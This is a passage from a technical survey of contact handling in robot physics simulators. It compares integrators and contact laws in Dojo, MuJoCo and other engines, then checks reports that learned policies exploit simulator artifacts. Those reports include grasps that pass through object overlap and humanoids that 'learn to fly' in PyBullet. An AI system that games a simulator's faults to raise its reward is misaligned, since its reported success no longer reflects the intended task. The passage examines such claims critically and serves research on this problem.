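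The integrator prevents overlap by enforcing the no-overlap condition on both position and velocity. An extra unknown in the position update moves the bodies to non-overlapping positions without changing their velocities. This form of penetration correction is named after Gear, Gupta and Leimkuhler. If the 1 kg block starts 5 mm deep, lifting it out adds 0.049 J of potential energy but no speed.

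Newton's impact law acts only on velocity. Coulomb friction also acts on velocity, but while a contact sticks, its slip velocity and slip acceleration must both be zero, so the method enforces friction at both the velocity and acceleration levels. An earlier extension of generalized-α to friction used positions and velocities instead.

Capobianco and colleagues tested their method on benchmarks that each isolate one difficulty, such as transitions between slipping and sticking, redundant contacts, Painlevé's paradox or flexible bodies. They report that the method reproduced frictional contact adequately and without overlap.

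### Rotating bodies and elastic collisions

Three-angle descriptions of a body's orientation break down at certain orientations, and numerical errors can turn a rotation matrix into one that also stretches the body. A Lie group integrator updates the orientation by multiplying one rotation by another, so the result is always a rotation.

Tran and Leok combined this with the collision integrator of Fetecau and colleagues. Their main example is an ellipsoid that bounces elastically on a plane. If x is the position of its centre, R its rotation matrix, n the upward normal and A a diagonal matrix of its three semi-axes, the gap is

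φ = nᵀx − ‖A Rᵀn‖.

The last term is the ellipsoid's half-height in its current orientation.

A cube has no unique normal at a corner, so the direction of the floor's contact force is undefined there. Tran and Leok round the corners slightly, which gives a well-defined normal but introduces a small error in shape. They also cover tilted planes and shapes built from several ellipsoids.

They leave inelastic collisions and friction to later extensions. One could replace the energy condition at impact with Newton's impact law, as for a particle, but the program would then also need a rule for bodies that come to rest.

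### Contact on the next position

Most simulators describe a robot's pose by its joint angles. Brüdigam and colleagues instead give every body its own position and orientation, called maximal coordinates, and impose the joints as constraints. This produces many more unknowns, but most of the entries in the resulting matrix are zero. For robots without closed loops, their solver's computing time grows in proportion to the number of bodies and ground contacts.

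Contact enters as a condition on the position at the end of the step:

0 ≤ λ_N ⊥ φ(q⁺) ≥ 0.

Because this condition uses the true gap and not a linear approximation, curved and rotating bodies also end the step without overlap.

Suppose the 1 kg block approaches the floor at 1 m/s, without gravity, and is 4 mm above it when a 10 ms step begins. The contact impulse slows the block to 0.4 m/s, so it ends the step exactly on the floor, and the next step stops it. Its kinetic energy falls from 0.5 J to 0.08 J and then to zero. Such a landing cannot add energy on a flat floor, but it never produces a bounce. The floor also begins to push while the block is still 4 mm away, so friction can act on a foot up to one step too early.

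The condition also requires any existing overlap to be removed within one step. If the block starts 5 mm deep and the step is 1 ms, it must move upward at 5 m/s, and it would then rise about 1.3 m. Under Moreau's contact law, the same block would stay where it was. An engine that uses this condition prevents overlap from developing, but the scene must start without any.

Brüdigam and colleagues simulated a 1 kg cube falling from 0.4 m with a 10 ms time step. In MuJoCo, with its default contact settings and Euler integrator, the cube sank 2.7 cm into the ground. In their engine, it stopped 43 micrometres above the ground. Chains of more than 20 spheres sank at least 10 cm in MuJoCo, and chains of more than 44 failed to run.

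These tests changed the integrator and the contact law at the same time, but the equations show that the contact law prevents the overlap. Any integrator that imposed φ(q⁺) ≥ 0 would stop the cube at the surface. Separate tests of the integrator used pendulums and linkages without contact. The integrator kept the energy error of a frictionless double pendulum bounded, while a second-order Runge–Kutta method added energy.

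For friction the engine uses a four-sided inscribed pyramid, with the errors in strength and direction that this shape brings.

### Dojo

*Dojo* (Howell, Le Cleac'h and colleagues, 2022) keeps the maximal coordinates and the condition on the next position but replaces the friction pyramid with the round friction cone. Together with the maximum dissipation principle and the no-overlap condition, the cone gives the exact law for inelastic contact.

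The solver is an interior-point method. It replaces λ_Nφ = 0 with

λ_Nφ = κ

for a small positive κ, relaxes the friction conditions in a similar way, and solves a sequence of problems as κ shrinks towards zero. While κ is positive, the floor pushes from a distance of κ/λ_N. The relaxed friction always opposes the slip directly, but it needs a little slip to act. If a contact uses a fraction r of its available friction, the friction equations give a slip speed of

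‖c_T‖ = rκ/(μλ_N(1 − r²)).

For the 1 kg block on the floor, with μ = 0.5, a 10 ms step and a sideways push of 3 N, the creep speed is 0.2 mm/s if the solver stops with κ at its tolerance of 10⁻⁵. The user can therefore reduce creep by tightening the solver's tolerance, without changing the contact law.

Howell and colleagues compared Dojo with MuJoCo in three simulations but did not say which version of MuJoCo they used. In the first simulation, they dropped a model of the humanoid robot Atlas onto a flat floor and measured how far its feet sank into the floor.

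| Time step | MuJoCo | Dojo |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | simulation failed | no overlap |
| 10 ms | 28 mm | no overlap |
| 1 ms | 46 mm | no overlap |

In Dojo, the feet stopped less than a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre above the floor, which suggests that the solver usually reduces κ far below its tolerance. In MuJoCo, the shorter step gave more overlap, so the main cause is probably MuJoCo's compliant contact model rather than step size.

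In the sliding test, a box with an initial sideways velocity lands and slides. With a four-sided pyramid as the friction cone, the box drifted off course in both engines. With round cones, it slid straight in Dojo and turned slightly in MuJoCo. This is the most informative of the three tests because the two Dojo runs used the same variational integrator with different friction cones, which shows that the round cone prevented the drift and the integrator alone did not.

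The conservation test used a free-floating astronaut model that moved its joints at random for one second. In MuJoCo, momentum and energy drifted at every step length from 1 ms to 100 ms. Dojo conserved linear and angular momentum to machine precision, and its energy oscillated within bounds over 100 seconds, with smaller oscillations at shorter steps. The size of MuJoCo's drift may depend on the integrator, since MuJoCo offers a Runge–Kutta and a semi-implicit Euler method.

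Howell and colleagues turned off gravity, contact, joint limits, springs and damping for this test. The test therefore supports the variational integrator in smooth motion but provides no evidence about energy during contact. Dojo's better results in the drop and sliding tests come from its contact law and the solver that enforces it.

Greater accuracy takes more computing time. Dojo simulated Atlas in real time with 65 steps per second, and Howell and colleagues expect their approach to remain slower than MuJoCo's. The equations are not convex, so the solver may fail to converge, although Howell and colleagues did not find this a problem in practice. Simple and Kamino, the more recent engines that also aim for the exact law, use ADMM instead of an interior-point method.

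### Which artifacts remain

The table assumes that each method's contact solver converges.

| Method | No-overlap condition acts on | Removes by construction | Reduces | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moreau-type variational scheme | velocity, once bodies touch or overlap | lift-off, creep | energy drift between impacts | overlap |
| Nonsmooth generalized-α | position and velocity | overlap, lift-off, creep | position error between impacts | no long-term energy bound |
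| Lie group collision integrator | position, at the located impact | overlap in the impacts it detects | energy drift | friction, inelastic impact and rest not covered |
| Engine of Brüdigam and colleagues | position at the end of the step | overlap, lift-off | energy drift in smooth motion, creep | friction depends on direction, no rebound |
| Dojo | position at the end of the step | overlap, lift-off, directional friction | energy drift in smooth motion, creep | no rebound |

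The Moreau-type and generalized-α schemes use Newton's impact law, which can add energy when friction acts and the coefficient of restitution e is positive. Dojo and the engine of Brüdigam and colleagues avoid this only because they do not simulate rebound. Both engines also treat bodies as rigid, so neither can determine how hard two locked fingers squeeze a block.

### Planning and learning with exact contact

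Hard contact is difficult for gradient-based optimizers. If a box rests on the floor, an upward force smaller than its weight does not move it, so the gradient of the box's height with respect to the force is zero. An optimizer that starts from zero force therefore cannot use the gradient to find that a larger force would lift the box.

Dojo computes gradients from an intermediate problem with κ = 3 × 10⁻⁴, in which contact is slightly soft. For the 1 kg block and a 50 ms step, the floor in that problem pushes on the block from about 0.6 mm away. The simulated motion still comes from the hard problem, so the optimizer finds its search direction using soft contact but scores the result using hard contact. A compliant simulator uses soft contact for both.

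Howell and colleagues used these gradients in a trajectory optimizer called iterative LQR. For comparison they ran the same optimizer with MuJoCo, estimating gradients by finite differences.

| Task | Dojo | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Move a box 1 m sideways | 30 iterations, cost 14.5 | 95 iterations, cost 13.5 |
| Lift a box 1 m | 106 iterations, cost 14.5 | failed |
| Move a hopping robot to a target pose | 96 iterations, cost 8.9 | 66 iterations, cost 26.7 |
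| Walk a four-legged robot to a target | 20 iterations, cost 0.02 | not tested |

The hopping robot's costs in Dojo and MuJoCo are not directly comparable because the two engines used similar but not identical models and cost functions. Dojo used steps of 50 or 100 ms, while MuJoCo needed 10 ms. Howell and colleagues credit the variational integrator for Dojo's stability at long steps, but they did not test Dojo's contact solver with another integrator, so it is unknown how much each contributed. They found that the two engines gave similar final results, except for the failed lift.

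They also trained simple walking controllers in Dojo for two standard simulated robots, the half-cheetah and the ant, with one learning method that used Dojo's gradients and another that tried random changes. Averaged over the best three of five runs, the half-cheetah scored 44 with gradients and 46 without, and the ant scored 54 with gradients and 64 without, with wide variation between runs. The gradient method needed 5,000 simulation steps instead of 30,000 for the half-cheetah, and 20,000 instead of 200,000 for the ant. But it also computed one gradient per step, which took 1.2 times as long as a simulation step for the half-cheetah and 2.3 times as long for the ant. Including that time reduces the method's advantage from a factor of six for the half-cheetah and ten for the ant to about three for both.

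Brüdigam and colleagues trained a model of the four-legged Unitree A1 by random search over five gait parameters. After 100 attempts it walked more than 12 m in 10 seconds. They argue that its gait is more likely to work on a real robot than one learned with overly soft contact, but they did not test this.

The only real-world data in these experiments are recordings of a box thrown onto a table. Howell and colleagues fitted the box's shape and friction coefficient by matching Dojo's one-step predictions to the recordings, and the results were within 5% of the reference values. This shows that the exact inelastic law can fit real impacts of a hard object, but not that it fits them better than a compliant law would. Dojo's collision detection handled only contact between flat surfaces and points, spheres or capsules, so the published experiments do not include grasping. Howell and colleagues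 call transfer to real robots perhaps the most important remaining question.

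## What optimizers gain from contact artifacts in experiments

Calculations show that a planner that minimizes squeezing force can exploit a four-sided friction pyramid by rolling the wrist, and that a hopping controller can gain energy from a contact spring by timing its landings. Experiments are needed to show whether planners and learning algorithms exploit such errors in practice. Many writers assert that they do without measuring it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026), for example, lists overlap, spurious impulses and contacts that stick when they should slide as errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

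Three easily confused claims need separate tests: that a simulator has a contact artifact, that an optimizer benefits from it, and that a better integrator would have prevented it. Comparing a simulation with a known solution can establish the artifact without any optimizer. Showing a benefit requires optimizing under both the faulty contact model and a corrected one. Testing whether a better integrator would have prevented the artifact requires changing the integrator while keeping the contact law the same.

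A policy tuned to one simulator may do worse in any other, so a lower score after a change of simulator does not prove that the policy was exploiting an artifact. Let S(A, B) be the score of a policy optimized in simulator A and tested in simulator B, where A has the artifact and B does not. If the policy optimized in A exploits the artifact, S(A, B) should be well below S(A, A), while S(B, A) should be about as high as S(B, B).

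The wrist example behaves this way. With the pyramid, the planner finds a light squeeze that drops the block under the round cone. With the round cone, it finds a firmer squeeze that also holds under the pyramid. An ordinary mismatch between simulators would tend to make each plan do worse in the other simulator. None of the experiments below reports all four scores.

### A walking controller under three contact laws

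Le Lidec and colleagues came closest to changing only the contact law. In their walking test with the four-legged Solo-12, the relaxed law and RaiSim's law changed the robot's speed on bumpy, slippery ground, where its feet slid, but hardly affected it on flat ground with good grip.

The integrator was the same throughout, so the difference in how the robot walked came from the contact law and its solver. But the experiment does not show that the controller gained anything. Le Lidec and colleagues report a different speed rather than a better score, and they tested one existing controller instead of optimizing one for each law. A policy trained under the relaxed law might learn to drag its feet because sliding lifts them, but their test could not show this.

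### Cabinets that rebound

Pham (2026), in *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects*, held the learning algorithm fixed and varied the simulated objects with moving parts, such as a laptop, a toilet and a cabinet with a drawer. Each object had four versions that differed in properties such as mass, joint friction, stiffness and damping. People set these properties by hand for one version, a vision-language model estimated them for two others, and Pham's method produced the fourth by checking such estimates in a simulator.

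For each version, Pham used the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO to train a simulated robot arm in Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's robot-learning framework. The reward measured how far the arm had moved the joint towards its target. Training ran for 3,000 iterations in 4,096 parallel simulations, without tuning for individual tasks.

The trained policies had a 100% success rate at closing all four cabinets, although three cabinets behaved implausibly. One drawer resisted closing, and two oscillated after the arm pushed them shut. Pham reports that the policies coped by pushing repeatedly, and concludes that learning agents can exploit simulator-specific artifacts.

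The cabinet result shows only that the policies could overcome the faulty dynamics. They did not benefit from them, since the success rate was also 100% with the well-behaved cabinet. In the other eight tasks, poor object models mostly made learning fail, and the hand-specified objects and one set of estimated objects produced no successes. Over all nine tasks, the average success rate was 98% with Pham's refined objects and between 11% and 46% with the others.

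The cabinets show that a high success rate does not rule out bad physics. The rate is also imprecise here because there were few test runs. The stapler task's success rates of 11.11% and 77.78% match 1/9 and 7/9, which suggests about nine runs per task. Nine successes in nine runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 70%.

Pham attributes the cabinets' behaviour to excessive restoring forces or poorly chosen damping in the drawer joint, not to the contact solver. The images of this behaviour come from a separate, pretrained policy. A structure-preserving integrator would not correct such a drawer, because it would simulate the overly strong spring more accurately.

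### Peg insertion with and without a penalty on overlap

*IndustReal* (2023) describes a more direct attempt to stop a policy from using overlap. A simulated robot arm learns to insert a peg into a socket in Isaac Gym, an NVIDIA simulator that runs many copies of a scene on a graphics processor. Some overlap between peg and socket is unavoidable at practical speeds. After each episode, a separate program samples 1,000 points on and inside the peg and finds d, the greatest depth that any of them has sunk into the socket.

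The experiment leaves the physics unchanged and compares four ways of using this depth in training:

- ignore it;
- discard every episode in which d exceeds 1 mm;
- multiply the episode's total reward by 1 − tanh(d/ε), where ε is a constant, so that deeper overlap earns less;
- discard the deep episodes and reduce the reward of the rest.

Each resulting policy then attempted the insertion 1,000 times for each of five random seeds. The combined method succeeded in 85–88% of trials, whether all insertions counted or only those with less than 0.5 mm of overlap. The other three methods never exceeded 40%, even when all insertions counted.

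The policy trained without a penalty did not score well even when overlapping insertions counted as successes, which suggests that overlap was not a shortcut to insertion. Penalizing overlap therefore did not reduce success, and it apparently made the task easier to learn. Without the penalty, the policy may have got stuck pressing the peg into the socket wall, which brings the peg closer to its target and so earns partial reward without leading to an insertion. But discarding the episodes with deep overlap should have removed most of that reward, and doing only that did not help. The experiment therefore shows that the treatment of overlap matters greatly in training, but not what the unpenalized policies gained from overlap.

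The same project also found a simulator error that affected the real robot. The learned policies at first stopped short of their targets, and removing arbitrary friction and damping from the simulation partly solved the problem. Developers often add such terms to keep a simulation stable. A more stable integrator might help indirectly by making some of them unnecessary, but the project did not test this.

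### Overlap in simulated grasps

Programs that search for ways to hold an object usually score each candidate grasp in a physics simulator. A grasp that begins with the fingers deep inside the object can pass simply because the overlap prevents the object from moving. *Dexonomy* (2025) therefore counts any grasp with more than 1 cm of penetration as a failure in its MuJoCo test.

*D-Grasp* (2021) measures this effect in RaiSim. One baseline places a simulated human hand in a recorded grasp pose and tries to hold that pose. A second baseline first adjusts the pose to put the finger parts that should touch the object on its surface. The object must then stay in the hand for five seconds with no table beneath it.

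On the training grasps, the adjustment raised the average overlap from 4.6 to 9.2 cm³ and the success rate from 31% to 39%. Overlap increased for all 20 objects, and success for 16. According to *D-Grasp*, a large overlap can entangle an object in the hand so that it cannot fall. However, the adjustment also improved the intended contacts, so overlap may explain only part of the gain. The overlap volumes come from detailed hand and object shapes, not the simplified shapes that RaiSim used for collisions.

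These baselines do not learn from the simulator. The policy that *D-Grasp* trains in RaiSim held the objects in 70% of cases with only 1.8 cm³ of overlap. It had to approach each object from outside, whereas the baselines started with the hand already in place. For a bowl, the adjusted baseline and the trained policy each succeeded in 62% of cases, but the baseline had almost five times as much overlap. An optimizer that can choose the starting pose would have more opportunity to exploit the artifact than one that must reach it through simulated contact.

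Overlap can also ruin a grasp. *DextER* (2026) attributes 14.7% of its grasp generator's failures to slight penetration that made the simulation fail. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes how the simulator in standard robot benchmarks may eject an object that the policy placed correctly. In *GraspADMM*'s (2026) MuJoCo comparison of six grasp-generation methods, the method with the most penetration, 16.6 mm, succeeds in 7.8% of attempts, while the two with essentially none succeed in 60.5% and 74.6%. The comparison follows *Dexonomy*'s test settings, so the low score may partly reflect a rule against deep overlap.

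Changing the physics engine seems at first to give a clearer result. In *Bimanual Grasp Synthesis for Dexterous Robot Hands*, Shao and Xiao (2024) generated grasps for two robot hands and tested them in Isaac Gym. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 learning methods for robot hands, reports a 54% success rate for Shao and Xiao's method. *BiDexGrasp* (2026) reports only 26.8% for the same method in MuJoCo, with a penetration depth of 1.52 cm.

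Abuelsamen describes this as a second test of the same grasps, but *BiDexGrasp* describes newly generated ones. The new test also used its own objects, friction coefficient and final squeezing motion. Shao and Xiao rejected grasps with more than 1.5 mm of total penetration, a tenth of the limit in the MuJoCo test, so many of the new grasps would probably have failed the original test too. The lower score therefore does not measure how much the original grasps depended on Isaac Gym's contact model.

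Scoring rules can reward an artifact even if no policy has learned to exploit it. Abuelsamen describes a simulated handover task whose reported success rate of 94% includes episodes in which the simulator failed to resolve a collision and the object passed through the giver's hand.

The survey also found no learned hand controller whose finger penetration had been measured in the same physics that produced its motion. Without that measurement, readers can't tell whether a high success rate comes from a good grip or from fingers inside the object. Abuelsamen recommends reporting the mean and maximum depth over all test runs, calculated by a program not used in the reward. A policy trained to reduce one measure of overlap may learn to score well on it without gripping properly.

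### Robots that learned to fly

The most striking reports of contact exploits are also the least well diagnosed. In the best-known older report, some of the virtual creatures that Karl Sims evolved in 1994 reportedly gained energy from a fault in the collision handling. This is an anecdote about an early simulator rather than a controlled comparison.

In *The humanoid can fly in Pybullet*, a post on the PyBullet simulator's forum, tingxfan reports that a simulated humanoid learned to fly. The learning method was driven by curiosity, and such methods usually reward an agent for reaching situations it cannot yet predict. This reward could lead an agent to seek out a simulator fault even if the fault served no other goal. Another user wanted a four-legged robot to learn to jump, but it also learned to fly. A third described a robot that shot into the air whenever it began to fall over, but did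 not mention any learning.

These users saw optimizers produce impossible motion, but nobody in the discussion identified the cause. Erwin Coumans, who maintains PyBullet, suggested that the robots might be hitting their joint limits or using too much torque, or that the simulation's time step might be too large. He recommended smaller torques and shorter steps, but nobody in the discussion reported whether either worked.

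The motion of the robot's centre of mass could narrow down the cause. Motor torques, joint-limit forces and collisions between the robot's own limbs are internal, so they cannot change its total momentum. While nothing else touches a robot of mass m, only gravity should change its vertical momentum, by −mgΔt per step. A variational integrator reproduces this exactly, apart from rounding and solver error. If a robot stays aloft without touching anything, the simulator is computing its momentum incorrectly, and a variational integrator could prevent the error.

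If the ground gives the robot one very large push and its centre of mass then follows an ordinary parabola, the error is in the contact force, and a better integrator would compute the same flight. The users' descriptions of "flying" do not show whether this happened.

### What a test of the integrator would require

The table sets out what each experiment varied and what it says about an optimizer's gain.

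| Experiment | What varied | Artifact | Did an optimizer gain from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with Solo-12 | contact law and solver | errors at sliding feet | not shown |
| Closing a cabinet | physical properties of the object | rebound and oscillation from the joint | no |
| Inserting a peg | use of overlap in training | overlap | unclear |
| Holding objects in *D-Grasp* | starting pose of the hand | overlap | score rose, but the baselines did not learn from the simulator |
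| Two-handed grasps | engine, friction, objects and squeeze | overlap | not shown |
| Flying robots | nothing | undiagnosed | apparently |

None of these experiments changes only the integrator, so none directly tests whether a better integrator would have prevented an exploit. The comparison of Dojo with MuJoCo does not isolate the integrator's effect either, because the two engines also differ in contact law.

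An older grasping test at least varied the time step. As Abuelsamen describes it, Erez and colleagues closed a simulated hand around a capsule using fixed springs and dampers, then looked for the longest time step at which the hand still held the capsule in each of four engines. These limits ranged from milliseconds to tens of microseconds, a factor of 500, and MuJoCo tolerated the longest steps. However, the engines differed in more than their integrators, the researchers had developed MuJoCo themselves, and no optimizer was involved. The test shows that time stepping can determine whether a simulated grasp holds, but not which part of the engine is responsible.

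A direct test would combine two integrators with two contact laws and optimize a policy separately in each of the four simulators. Testing every policy in all four would show whether its advantage disappears when the integrator changes, when the contact law changes, or only when both change. The contact solver would need to reach the same accuracy in every run, because error from an unfinished solve could be mistaken for an effect of the integrator.

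Hopping, catching and striking would be better tasks for comparing integrators than a steady grasp, because small errors in timing and energy can change their outcome. In a steady grasp nothing moves, so two integrators that use the same contact law and solve it fully should agree on whether the forces balance.
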